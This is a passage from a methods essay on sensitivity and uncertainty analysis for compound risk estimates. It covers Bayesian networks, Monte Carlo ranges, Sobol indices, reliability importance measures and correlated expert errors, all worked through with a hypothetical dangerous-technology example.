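f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d).

Here a, b, c and d are constants that depend on the other inputs. In 2000, Uffe Kjærulff and Linda van der Gaag published an efficient way to find such constants, so the analyst doesn't have to recalculate a large network thousands of times.

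The worked example is small enough to do by hand. Suppose, as in the earlier check on the near miss, that a near miss has a probability of 50% with a dangerous technology, and let x be its probability with a harmless one. The posterior odds are then (1/99) × (0.5/x) × 3 × 2 × 0.5, or 1/(66x), and the final probability is

f(x) = 1 / (66x + 1).

At the original judgment of x = 10%, this gives 13.2%. If x is 20%, the result falls by about 6 points, to 7.0%. If x is 2%, it rises by 30 points, to 43%. The curve is steep at low values of x, bends near 10%, and is nearly flat at high values.

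In *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, van der Gaag and Renooij (2013) warn about this bend, which they call the shoulder and define as the point where the slope is 1 or −1. One input in their network for staging cancer of the oesophagus was the probability of a false positive when doctors use ultrasound to check the neck for metastases, which the experts put at 0.07. For one patient, the slope was only 0.53 at that value but 4.74 at 0.02. An analyst who looked only at the slope at the estimate would have missed an input that needed checking. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore recommend checking every input that has a slope above 1 or a value close to the shoulder.

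Which inputs matter also depends on the evidence. Without any patient data, 206 of the 932 probabilities in the oesophagus network could affect the computed probabilities for the stage of the cancer. With data from real patients, the number varied by patient and reached 826. An analyst who checks a model only before adding evidence can therefore miss most of the inputs that matter later. Software now automates much of this work, but *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson, 2021) reports that few people who build such networks had been validating them, although the number was growing.

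### A limit on the effect of one input

Is there a limit to how far an error in one probability can move the answer? In percentage points there is no useful one, since a tiny change in a probability near zero can move the answer by half the scale. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, a paper they first presented in 2001, proved that there is a limit if we measure both changes in odds. Let x be the probability that an analyst changes, for a variable with two possible values, and let y be any probability that the network produces. Then

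|ln O′(y) − ln O(y)| ≤ |ln O′(x) − ln O(x)|,

where O is the odds before the change and O′ the odds after it. If the analyst doubles the odds of an input, the odds of the answer can at most double or halve. This holds whatever the shape of the network and whatever its other numbers.

To prove this, Chan and Darwiche first show that the rate at which y changes with x is at most y(1 − y) / [x(1 − x)]. Separating the terms in y from those in x gives dy / [y(1 − y)] ≤ dx / [x(1 − x)]. The integral of 1 / [x(1 − x)] is the log-odds of x, so integrating both sides gives the result.

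They illustrate it with a small network about a fire alarm. There is smoke in a building but no report of people leaving, and the network puts the probability of fire at 25%. An expert thinks it should be at least 50%, which means tripling the odds. Five inputs could achieve this by themselves:

| Input | Present value | Value needed | Factor by which its odds change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of fire | 1% | 3% | 3 |
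| Smoke when there is no fire | 1% | 0.3% | 3.4 |
| Prior probability of tampering with the alarm | 2% | 80% | 200 |
| Report when nobody is leaving | 1% | 77.6% | 340 |
| People leaving when there is no alarm | 0.1% | 92.3% | 12,000 |

No factor is below 3, as the theorem requires. Only the first two changes are believable, so an expert who insists on 50% should reconsider one of those two numbers.

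The prior for fire reaches the limit exactly, as does the prior in any compound estimate, because the posterior odds are proportional to the prior odds. If a critic of the worked example would set the prior at 0.1% instead of 1%, the odds fall by a factor of 10 and the final probability falls from 13.2% to 1.5%. More evidence doesn't reduce this factor, but it can push the probability so close to 0 or 100% that the factor makes almost no difference in percentage points.

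For other inputs, the effect can be well below the limit. Raising the probability of a near miss with a dangerous technology from 50% to 80% multiplies its odds by 4, but the likelihood ratio and the posterior odds increase by a factor of only 1.6. That probability can't exceed 100%, so correcting it could at most double the likelihood ratio, from 5 to 10. If the true ratio is 25, the experts must have overestimated how often harmless technologies have near misses.

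The theorem covers a change to one probability at a time, and checking inputs singly can make an estimate look more robust than it is. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, Chan and Darwiche (2012) return to the fire alarm, now with smoke and people leaving, and ask what would lower the probability of tampering from 2.87% to 1%. Changing several of the probabilities that the alarm goes off is enough, but no single change to them is, so an analyst who varied them one at a time might conclude that they are irrelevant.

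### Experiments with deliberate errors

Several researchers tested robustness by adding random errors to a medical network and counting how often its diagnoses got worse. Their results seem to contradict each other, but much of the difference comes from the size of the errors and how the researchers scored the answers.

In a 1990 study, *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, Ng and Abramson (2013) tested Pathfinder, a network that uses more than 100 symptoms to distinguish 63 diseases of the lymph system. They added a random number from a bell curve centred on zero to every conditional probability. For each size of error, they made five altered networks and ran each on 60 classic cases with known diagnoses, which gave 300 test diagnoses. Even very small errors made Pathfinder noticeably worse.

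The result surprised them, and they corrected it in a follow-up with the same main title (Ng and Abramson, 2013). Their first method had altered probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which the expert had used to mean impossible and certain. It had also distorted small probabilities disproportionately, since adding 0.01 hardly changes a probability of 0.5 but makes one of 0.001 eleven times as large. In the new version they left 0 and 1 unchanged and added the errors to the log-odds. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses in both versions.

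| Standard deviation of the error | Error added to the probability | Error added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.025 | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% | 90.3% |

Ng and Abramson concluded that slight variations have little effect on Pathfinder, but the errors in the last column are small. A standard deviation of 0.25 in the log-odds corresponds to an error factor of about 1.5, while even the firmest inputs in the worked example have an error factor of 2. The two columns are also hard to compare because the same standard deviation means a much larger error in the first. For a probability of 0.5, a typical error in the bottom row is about 0.25 in the first column and 0.06 in the second.

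Ng and Abramson also noticed in the earlier study that errors did the most damage to diagnoses that depend on a single sign, such as hairy cell leukaemia, which the network recognises by the hairy cells. Diagnoses that drew on many features were less affected. The worked example may have the same weakness, because it has only four pieces of evidence and one of them contributes most of the case for danger.

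*The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996) reports experiments with much larger errors. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013) summarises the design and tries to explain the outcome. The team took three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables, from a larger medical knowledge base. They separately altered the probabilities that a disease causes a finding, the probabilities that a finding appears without any of the modelled causes, and the prior probabilities of the diseases. For each network and each kind of probability, they made ten random versions at each of three sizes of error. Including the three originals, this gave 273 networks, which they ran 291,200 times in total.

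At the smallest setting, about a third of the errors multiplied or divided the odds of an input by more than 10. At the largest, about a third did so by more than 1,000. The average probability that the networks gave to the correct diagnosis still fell only modestly, except at the largest setting, where it dropped sharply for two of the three kinds of input. Errors in the links from diseases to findings did the most harm, specifically to the diagnosis of patients who had the disease. On average, such errors make the evidence look weaker, so the networks became more likely to miss the disease.

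One of Henrion and colleagues' two explanations is that many of the correct answers were near 0 or 100%, where p(1 − p) is tiny. Given all the evidence, the original networks gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 97.8%.

The other explanation is how Henrion and colleagues scored the networks. Suppose 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. A system that always answers 70% gives the true answer an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. A system that answers 100% half the time and 40% the other half gets the same score, because its answers also average 70%. The researchers conclude that such errors do not matter when we average over many cases.

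That conclusion depends on a poor measure, because a system that answered 100% for all these patients would score 0.7, better than the correct answer would. If we score by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better, the steady system gets 0.21 and the erratic one 0.30. Someone estimating the risk of a single catastrophe also has no series of cases over which the errors could cancel.

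Chan and Darwiche found in their experiments that networks were more sensitive than these studies suggested. Their limit on the slope explains both findings. An answer near 0 or 100% barely moves in percentage points, and the 1996 experiments had confirmed robustness for answers of 90% or more. An answer can move most when it is in the middle of the scale and depends on inputs near 0 or 100%, as with the apple trees. Van der Gaag and Renooij also found considerable sensitivity in the oesophagus network, and concluded that robustness may vary between applications.

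### Why rare catastrophes are different

A catastrophe with a probability of 0.1% is near the end of the scale too, so by the same reasoning its estimate should be robust. In percentage points it is. But a small change in percentage points can be a large change in the risk, as the effect of doubling one likelihood ratio shows:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points | Probability multiplied by |
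|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 1.005 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.33 |
| 13.2% | 23.3% | 10.1 | 1.77 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 2.00 |

Dividing the p(1 − p) rule by p gives the proportional change in the probability, which is 1 − p for each unit of log-odds. A small error in a likelihood ratio therefore changes the probability by nearly the same proportion when p is near zero, but hardly changes it when p is near 100%.

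The difference between 99% and 99.5% rarely affects a doctor's choice of treatment, but raising the probability of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people from 1% to 2% adds 10 million expected deaths. The diagnostic experiments measured changes in percentage points or counted correct diagnoses. A network that always answered "no catastrophe" would nearly always be counted as correct, and neither measure would reveal a doubling of a very small risk.

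The same confusion can arise with chains of conditional steps. Henrion shows that in a causal chain, an error in an early probability shrinks in absolute terms with every uncertain link that follows. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each with an estimated probability of 10% given the ones before, so that the estimated risk is 0.1%. If the first step really has a probability of 20%, that input is wrong by 10 percentage points and the result by only 0.1 of a point, but the true risk is 0.2%, twice the estimate.

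## Varying all inputs together to find which dominate

A tornado chart shows how the estimate changes if one judgment is wrong and the others are right. The experts in the worked example are more likely to be somewhat wrong about all five inputs, too high on some and too low on others. Analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation to see how such errors combine, recalculating the estimate thousands of times with random values for every input.

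### Monte Carlo simulation

The analyst starts by choosing a probability distribution for each input. The experts have given only an estimate and a 90% range for each. A common choice that fits such answers is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, an input with an error factor of k has a standard deviation, on the log scale, of

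σ = ln k / 1.645.

The computer then draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values and converts the odds to a probability. One run might draw prior odds of 1 to 70 and ratios of 1.5, 3.5, 1.6 and 0.75. The posterior odds are 6.3/70, or 0.09, and the probability is 8.3%. The next run might draw prior odds of 1 to 50 and ratios of 12, 2.5, 2 and 0.5, for a probability of 37.5%. After perhaps 10,000 runs, the analyst sorts the results, finds their mean and median, and drops the lowest 5% and the highest 5% to get the 90% range. With 10,000 runs, the random error in the mean is about 0.2 percentage points in this example. Halving that error takes four times as many runs, but extra runs don't correct errors in the experts' ranges.

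Graziadio and Wilson (2020), in *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations*, applied the method to a home urine test meant to warn people with a chronic lung disease of a flare-up. Data were scarce, so experts gave a best estimate, a low value and a high value for each probability in a model of what patients and doctors do. Graziadio and Wilson fitted a distribution to each set of answers and drew 200,000 samples. The 95% range for the probability that a patient with worrying symptoms has a flare-up and gets no treatment was 16.7% to 23.9% without the home test and 3.4% to 12.5% with it. These ranges don't overlap, so the benefit holds despite the experts' uncertainty. For hospital admissions, the ranges were 3.4% to 6.0% without the test and 1.9% to 8.2% with it, so the model gave no evidence of a reduction.

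The results also depend on how the analyst turns the experts' answers into distributions. When Graziadio and Wilson fitted the distributions to only the best estimates and high values from the same answers, the range for admissions with the test widened to between 1.1% and 10.5%.

### A shortcut for products

If a model only multiplies its inputs, and their errors are independent and lognormal, the analyst can calculate the range without a simulation. The final log-odds are the sum of the inputs' logarithms, so their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the variances of those logarithms. An input's variance share is the variance of its logarithm divided by the total.

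| Input | Error factor | Standard deviation of the log | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, near miss | 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Prior odds | 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 23% |
| B, laboratory result | 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 9% |
| C, simulation | 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 9% |
| D, safeguard test | 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 9% |
| Final log-odds | 9.9 | 1.39 | 1.94 | 100% |

The bottom row comes from working backwards. The square root of 1.94 is 1.39, and 1.39 × 1.645 is 2.29, so the posterior odds have an error factor of e^2.29, or about 9.9. Dividing and multiplying the odds of 0.152 by 9.9 gives 0.015 and 1.5, so the 90% range for the probability is 1.5% to 60%.

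Half of the variance comes from one judgment, the ratio for the near miss. If the experts learned that this ratio was exactly 5, the range would narrow to between 2.9% and 44%. If they instead learned that the ratio for the laboratory result was exactly 3, the range would still run from 1.7% to 57%.

The shortcut and the simulation above both assume that an expert who overestimates one input is no more likely to overestimate the next. If errors tend to go in the same direction, the range is wider, often by a lot. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends Monte Carlo methods for AI risk but criticizes published attempts to quantify that risk for often neglecting dependence between events.

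### Worst cases and simulated ranges

A cruder method sets all the inputs together to their most alarming values, then to their most reassuring ones. The error factors multiply to 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 120, and the probability ranges from 0.13% to 95%.

This range is much wider than the simulated one because independent errors partly cancel in the simulation. If n inputs each have an error factor of k, the worst-case error factor is k to the power n, and the simulated one is k to the power √n. For ten inputs with an error factor of 3, these are about 59,000 and 32. In the worked example, the chance that all five inputs are above the upper ends of their ranges is about 1 in 3 million. Other combinations can also produce a result above 95%, but under the simulation's assumptions, only about 1 run in 3,400 does so.

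The simulated range is the right one to report if the analyst can defend the shapes of the distributions and can either defend the independence of the errors or estimate their dependence. The worst-case range is right if nobody can rule out that the errors are all in the same direction. If the errors moved together perfectly, the worst-case range of 0.13% to 95% would be the 90% range. The worst-case range is also useful for testing a decision. A precaution worth taking at any probability above 0.1% is justified even at the bottom of that range, so the analyst doesn't need to settle the distributions first.

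Sometimes the experts can give only limits for a ratio, and nothing justifies a particular distribution between them. Treating every value between the limits as equally likely is a strong assumption too. If the ratio for the near miss is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 25, its median is 13, which makes the final probability 28%. If the logarithm of the ratio is equally likely to be anywhere between the same limits, the median ratio is 5 and the final probability is 13.2%. The experts have given the analyst no basis for choosing between these figures. Interval arithmetic avoids the choice by calculating the lowest and highest possible results without attaching probabilities to the values between them.

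Interval arithmetic guarantees that the result lies within the computed range only if no input can fall outside its own range, but each of the experts' 90% ranges has a 10% chance of missing the right value. The chance that at least one of the five misses is 41% if the misses are independent, and could be as high as 50% if they are not. An analyst who wants a 90% guarantee for the result, however the misses are related, can ask the experts for 98% ranges.

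Probability bounds require more information than bare limits but less than a full distribution. Suppose each input has a 5% chance of falling above its 90% range and a 5% chance of falling below it, and nothing else is known about the shapes of the distributions or the dependence between inputs. The result can exceed 95% only if at least one input is above its range, which has a probability of at most 5 × 5%, or 25%. In the simulation, the probability of a result above 95% was 0.03%. The difference comes entirely from the simulation's assumptions about shape and independence. Analysts can calculate such bounds for every possible result and plot them as two curves, called a probability box. The true distribution must lie between the curves.

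### Why the mean is higher than the median

The simulated results for the worked example have a median of 13.2%, the same as the original estimate, but a mean of 19.6%. The mean is higher because errors that are symmetrical in log-odds are lopsided in probability. An error of one standard deviation upward raises the estimate from 13.2% to 38%, while one of the same size downward lowers it only to 3.6%. When the median is above 50%, the mean is below it instead.

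The gap between the mean and the median is proportionally largest for rare events. When the probability is tiny, the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of the final log-odds. With the variance of 1.94 from the worked example, the mean is 2.6 times the median.

For a decision about expected harm, the headline figure should usually be the mean rather than the median. Someone who thinks the probability of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 39% should act as if it were 20%, because half of all such cases would have a 1% chance of disaster and half a 39% chance. If a precaution is worth taking only when the probability is above 15%, an analyst who reports just the median of 13.2% may lead a policymaker to reject it, even though the mean from the same simulation is above 15%.

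This argument works well for chains of steps and for multipliers, but likelihood ratios need more care because the evidence itself makes some values more plausible than others, as the earlier example with 0.01 and 0.19 showed. Unless the experts' ranges already allow for this, the analyst has to weight each run by how probable it makes the evidence. If the uncertainty about every ratio is split equally between its numerator and denominator, and the 1% is already the experts' average for the prior, this weighting brings the figure back to 13.2%.

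The mean also depends on how uncertain the experts say they are. If they gave the near miss an error factor of 10 instead of 5, the median would stay at 13.2% but the mean would rise to about 22%, with no new evidence of danger. An expert who gives a wide range out of caution therefore raises the mean estimate of the risk. Reports should label the headline figure as a mean or a median and give its range alongside.

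### Sobol indices

The variance shares in the table work because the log-odds are a plain sum. For other models, or for the same model measured on another scale, analysts use a more general definition from the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ for an output Y is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To calculate the index for Xᵢ, we fix Xᵢ at one value and average Y over all the other inputs. We repeat this for many values of Xᵢ, take the variance of the averages, and divide it by the total variance of Y. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains the index as the expected fraction by which the variance of Y would fall if we could fix Xᵢ.

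The first-order index leaves out interactions, which occur when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The total index includes them:

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The total index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every input except Xᵢ. The gap between an input's total and first-order indices measures how much it interacts with others. With independent inputs, the first-order indices add up to 100% only if there are no interactions. The total indices can add up to more because, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) points out, an interaction counts once for every input that takes part in it. An analyst could also calculate a separate index for every combination of inputs, but n inputs have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so few people go beyond pairs.

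*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses the product of two independent inputs as an example in which the first-order and total indices differ. The first-order index has a simple formula for a product of any number of independent inputs, Y = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ. Let μᵢ be the mean of input i, CVᵢ its coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean), and M the product of all the means.

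If we fix Xᵢ and average over the rest, each of the other inputs contributes its mean, so E[Y | Xᵢ] = Xᵢ × M/μᵢ. The variance of Xᵢ is CVᵢ² × μᵢ², so the variance of this average is

Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) = CVᵢ² × M².

For the total variance we need the mean of Y². The mean of Xⱼ² is its variance plus its squared mean, or μⱼ²(1 + CVⱼ²), and for independent inputs these means multiply. Subtracting the squared mean of Y gives

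Var(Y) = M² × [Π(1 + CVⱼ²) − 1],

where Π means the product over all the inputs. Dividing the one by the other, M² cancels:

Sᵢ = CVᵢ² / [Π(1 + CVⱼ²) − 1].

When all the coefficients of variation (CVs) are small, the denominator is close to the sum of their squares, and interactions hardly matter. The denominator grows much faster than that sum as the CVs get large, and the difference comes from interactions. The formula applies to the probability of a chain of steps and, in the worked example, to the posterior odds but not the posterior probability. For a lognormal input, CV² = e^(σ²) − 1, which is 1.60 for the near miss, 0.56 for the prior odds and 0.19 for each of the other inputs. The table compares the shares on three scales.

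| Input | Log-odds | Odds, first-order | Odds, total | Probability, first-order | Probability, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, near miss | 49% | 27% | 72% | 45% | 54% |
| Prior odds | 23% | 9% | 42% | 20% | 26% |
| B, C and D, each | 9% | 3% | 19% | 8% | 11% |

On the odds scale, the first-order shares add up to less than half of the variance. Most of the variance comes from runs in which several inputs are high together and multiply one another's effects. On the probability scale, interactions account for only about 11% of the variance, because even enormous odds can't take a probability above 100%.

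The inputs rank in the same order on every scale here only because all five distributions have the same shape. In a chain of two steps, for example, the order can depend on the scale. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that the first step has a probability of 50%, but see a 10% chance that a safeguard works and lowers it to 0.5%. They think the second step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 30%. On the log scale, the first step accounts for 86% of the variance, because the safeguard would cut the risk a hundredfold. On the probability scale, the first step accounts for 28% and the second for 65%, with the remaining 7% from their interaction. The first step's share is smaller on this scale because the safeguard probably doesn't work, and if it does, it lowers the overall risk by at most 15 percentage points.

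Someone who wants to know the expected number of deaths should use the probability scale and investigate the second step, while someone who wants to know the risk's order of magnitude should use logs and investigate the first. An analyst who says an input "drives the uncertainty" should therefore name the scale.

The Sobol' indices may also change with the assumed distributions, although the inputs' relative importance may hold up better (*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, 2018). This suggests that the ranking in the table above is more reliable than the exact percentages.

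A method that needs less computation is to calculate the squared correlation, R², between each input and the output across the runs of a simulation. R² equals the first-order index if the average output changes linearly with the input, and is smaller otherwise. In the lung disease study, hospital admissions without the home test depended mostly on how often patients went straight to an emergency department (R² = 0.56). With the test, they depended mostly on how often family doctors and nurses sent patients on to hospital (R² = 0.7). The test's accuracy in recognising a flare-up had little influence, which surprised Graziadio and Wilson.

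### The case against changing one input at a time

Statisticians who work on sensitivity analysis have long criticised the one-at-a-time method behind the tornado chart. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof that the method is inefficient.

The possible values of three inputs can be drawn as a cube, with the estimates at its centre. Changing one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points it reaches lie inside the sphere that just touches the faces, which fills about half of the cube. That share falls to 16% for the five inputs of the worked example and to 0.25% for ten inputs. The method covers even less than this, because it only moves along a few straight lines inside the sphere.

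Changing one input at a time is common, but estimates of how common vary widely. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a short article by Saltelli in UABDivulga, gives a figure of 96%, from a study that counted keywords instead of reading the papers. When Saltelli and colleagues read 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, they found that 34% changed one input at a time and 41% varied the inputs together. The rest had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear.

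The geometric argument shows that most combinations go unexamined, but it doesn't show that anything unexpected happens there. Nothing unexpected can happen in a sum, because the effect of changing two terms together is the total of their separate effects, whatever values the other terms take. Saltelli and colleagues accept that one-at-a-time analysis is adequate for linear models, and a product of likelihood ratios is linear once we take logs. Measured in log-odds, the bars of the tornado chart extend 1.61 in each direction for the near miss, 1.10 for the prior and 0.69 for each of the others. Squaring these lengths and dividing each square by the sum of the squares gives 49% for the near miss, 23% for the prior and 9% for each of the others, which are exactly the variance shares.

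So for a pure product, the critics' objection fails for the ranking of inputs on the log scale. It still holds for the range, since the longest bar in the tornado chart runs from 2.9% to 43%, while the simulated range is 1.5% to 60%. It also holds for combined effects on the probability scale. Raising the near miss to the top of its range adds 30 percentage points to the estimate and raising the prior adds 18, but raising both adds 56, which is more than the sum of 48. Few published models are pure products. Once a model adds a second route to the catastrophe, or uses one input in two places, taking logs no longer turns it into a sum.

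Saltelli and colleagues found that medical researchers often run a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the output's range and use a tornado chart to rank the inputs by influence. This is sensible for a model that only multiplies its inputs, though Saltelli and colleagues consider it a bad habit.

Following the economist Edward Leamer, they also suggest that modellers avoid varying all inputs at once partly because the resulting range may be too wide to be useful to whoever commissioned the model. This tempts modellers to narrow the inputs until the output looks respectable. A modeller embarrassed by a range of 1.5% to 60% could turn it into 2.5% to 47% by cutting the error factor of the near miss from 5 to 2, and a reader who saw only the result would not know. Anyone who checks a compound estimate should therefore ask when the experts gave their ranges and whether anyone changed them after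 seeing the output.

### Importance measures from reliability engineering

Engineers had the related problem of deciding which component of a plant matters most to its safety. They usually work with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that make the system fail. A chain of conditional steps is a very simple fault tree, in which the system failure is the catastrophe and occurs only if every step happens.

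Rausand's *Component Importance*, a set of slides for his textbook on reliability, lists six measures of a component's importance. The oldest, Birnbaum's from 1969, is the rate at which the system's failure probability changes with the failure probability of one component. It equals the probability that the other components are in a state where this one decides the outcome. For a chain of steps that must all happen, a step's importance is the product of the other steps' probabilities. If three steps have probabilities of 50%, 10% and 2%, the catastrophe has a probability of 0.1%, and the steps' importances are 0.2%, 1% and 5%. The least probable step has the highest importance, because raising its probability from 2% to 3% raises the total by half.

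Rausand points out that Birnbaum's measure ignores the component's own reliability, which the Fussell-Vesely measure takes into account. The Fussell-Vesely measure is the probability, given that the system has failed, that at least one minimal cut set containing the component has occurred. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures just sufficient to bring the system down, so removing any one of those failures would save it.

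This measure can't rank the steps in a single chain. Every step must happen, so there is only one minimal cut set, and each step has an importance of 100%. Rausand's "criticality importance", which is Birnbaum's measure multiplied by the component's failure probability and divided by the system's, is also 100% for every step. Both measures show the equal leverage described in the previous section.

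The Fussell-Vesely measure becomes informative when there are several routes to the same catastrophe. Suppose a second route has a probability of 0.3%, bringing the total to about 0.4%. Steps found only on the first route then have an importance of about 25%, so refining their estimates addresses only about a quarter of the risk. Steps found only on the second route have an importance of about 75%, and steps on both routes have 100%.

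None of these measures uses the experts' ranges, so they cannot replace variance shares. They show where a change in the world would reduce the risk most, whereas variance shares show which inputs' uncertainty contributes most to the spread of the result. Rausand suggests starting with rough figures, calculating Birnbaum's measure, and then looking for good data on the components that score highest. That is reasonable if the rough figures are about equally uncertain, but if a high-scoring component already has excellent data, more data will hardly narrow the result.

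American nuclear plants use such measures to decide which equipment needs special treatment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US nuclear regulator, reviewed the practice in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). In some applications, a component counted as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.1 or if its certain failure would multiply the risk by more than 100. It also counted if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its certain failure would more than double the risk. Other applications used different thresholds, and the committee noted that nobody knew how the thresholds related to the frequency of reactor accidents.

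The committee also warned that components can be insignificant individually but significant as a group. The same is true of judgments. In the worked example, the ratios for the laboratory result, the simulation and the safeguard test each account for only 9% of the variance in the log-odds, so an analyst might ignore them. Together they account for 28%, more than the prior does.

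## Evidence and errors that are not independent

The worked example's estimate of 13.2% and its range of 1.5% to 60% depend on two different assumptions of independence. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, and the simulated range is correct only if the experts' errors are independent. People often confuse these assumptions, but either can fail without the other. Two reports of the same event overlap even if the experts judge every ratio perfectly, and experts can misjudge every ratio in the same direction even if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. Overlap makes the estimate itself wrong, whereas shared errors widen the range without moving the median.

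### Overlapping evidence

Suppose the laboratory in the worked example tested the same prototype that had the near miss. If that prototype has a fault, the test will probably go badly even if the technology is otherwise harmless. The experts gave the laboratory result a ratio of 3 because they judged it by itself. The formula needs its ratio for somebody who already knows about the near miss:

P(A and B | H) / P(A and B | not-H) = [P(A | H) / P(A | not-H)] × [P(B | A and H) / P(B | A and not-H)].

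The probabilities in this table fit the experts' ratios of 5 and 3:

| | If H is true | If H is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, near miss | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| B, laboratory result, judged by itself | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| B, for somebody who knows about A | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| A and B, multiplied as if independent | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| A and B, correct | 45% | 7.5% | 6 |

After the near miss, a bad laboratory result was likely whether or not the hypothesis was true, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 6 instead of 15. The ratios for C and D still cancel, so the posterior odds are 6/99 and the probability is 5.7% instead of 13.2%.

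The overstatement grows quickly with the number of overlapping items. If an analyst finds five reports of one near miss and gives each a ratio of 5, the product is 3,125, which raises a 1% prior to 97%. Counting the near miss once gives the correct answer, 4.8%.

Dependence can weaken evidence, strengthen it or leave its strength unchanged. In the table, the near miss makes the laboratory result 1.5 times as probable if the hypothesis is true and 3.75 times as probable if it is false, which reduces the joint ratio from 15 to 15 × 1.5/3.75 = 6. If both factors were 1.5, the joint ratio would still be 15. If the first factor were 1.5 and the second were 1, meaning that the near miss had no effect on the probability of the laboratory result when the hypothesis is false, the joint ratio would be 22.5.

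Renooij shows in *Evidence Evaluation* that such effects can cancel, so multiplying dependent ratios doesn't necessarily produce a large error. Renooij also proved that ignoring the dependence between two pieces of evidence changes their joint probability under a hypothesis by at most 0.25. In 10,000 randomly generated models with two to four pieces of evidence, the error never exceeded 0.30, and for each type of model it averaged between 0.02 and 0.06.

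Those averages are differences between probabilities, but a likelihood ratio depends on proportions, so a small difference between small probabilities can change it a lot. In the table, assuming independence lowers the joint probability under not-H from 7.5% to 2%. That error of 0.055 is about average for Renooij's models with two pieces of evidence, but by itself it would make the likelihood ratio too high by a factor of 3.75. Assuming independence also makes the joint probability under H too low by a factor of 1.5, so the likelihood ratio ends up too high by a factor of 2.5.

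Ignoring dependence does little harm when the only question is which hypothesis is more probable. Many programs that sort cases into categories multiply ratios as if all the evidence were independent, and Renooij notes that they lose very little accuracy by doing so, because they only have to rank the right category first. In the worked example, "no catastrophe" is the more probable hypothesis whether the probability of catastrophe is 5.7% or 13.2%. The difference still matters for any decision whose threshold lies between the two.

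### Mistakes in the same direction

If the experts' errors are related, the variance of the final log-odds is no longer just the sum of the separate variances. Each pair of inputs adds a term:

Var(L) = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ rᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ.

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of input i, rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in inputs i and j, and the second sum includes every pair once.

Suppose the errors in the four likelihood ratios have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, perhaps because the technology alarms the experts, while the error in the prior is unrelated. The variance of the log posterior odds rises from 1.94 to 3.71, and the error factor of the posterior odds rises from 9.9 to 24. The 90% range widens from 1.5–60% to 0.6–78%. The median stays at 13.2%, but the mean rises from 19.6% to about 23%.

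Shared errors also change which source of uncertainty is largest. The correlation would be 0.5 if half of the variance in each log-ratio came from a tendency the experts bring to every question and half from mistakes specific to that question. In that case, the shared tendency accounts for 68% of the variance in the final log-odds, although the input table has no row for it. Mistakes specific to the near miss account for only 13%, compared with the 49% attributed to the near miss under the assumption of independence.

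The range of estimates also depends on the type of bias. Alarmed experts overrate the evidence of danger and underrate the safeguard test, so all four errors raise the probability. Experts who exaggerate the strength of every piece of evidence also overrate the safeguard test, which partly offsets their other errors. For these experts, the same strength of correlation gives a range of only 1.3% to 63%.

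Correlated errors do more damage as the number of inputs grows. If ten inputs each have an error factor of 3, the result has an error factor of 32 when the errors are independent and about 3,500 when every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Chains of conditional steps, such as those in estimates of AI takeover, have the same weakness. Judging each step given the earlier ones allows for dependence between the steps, but an expert who is too pessimistic about one step may still be too pessimistic about the rest.

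Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels whose experts had given ranges for quantities with known true values. For each answer, he recorded the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the true value fell. These percentiles had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts and 0.06 between questions. Experts therefore often erred in the same direction on the same questions, but an expert who was too high compared with colleagues on one question was hardly more likely to be too high on another.

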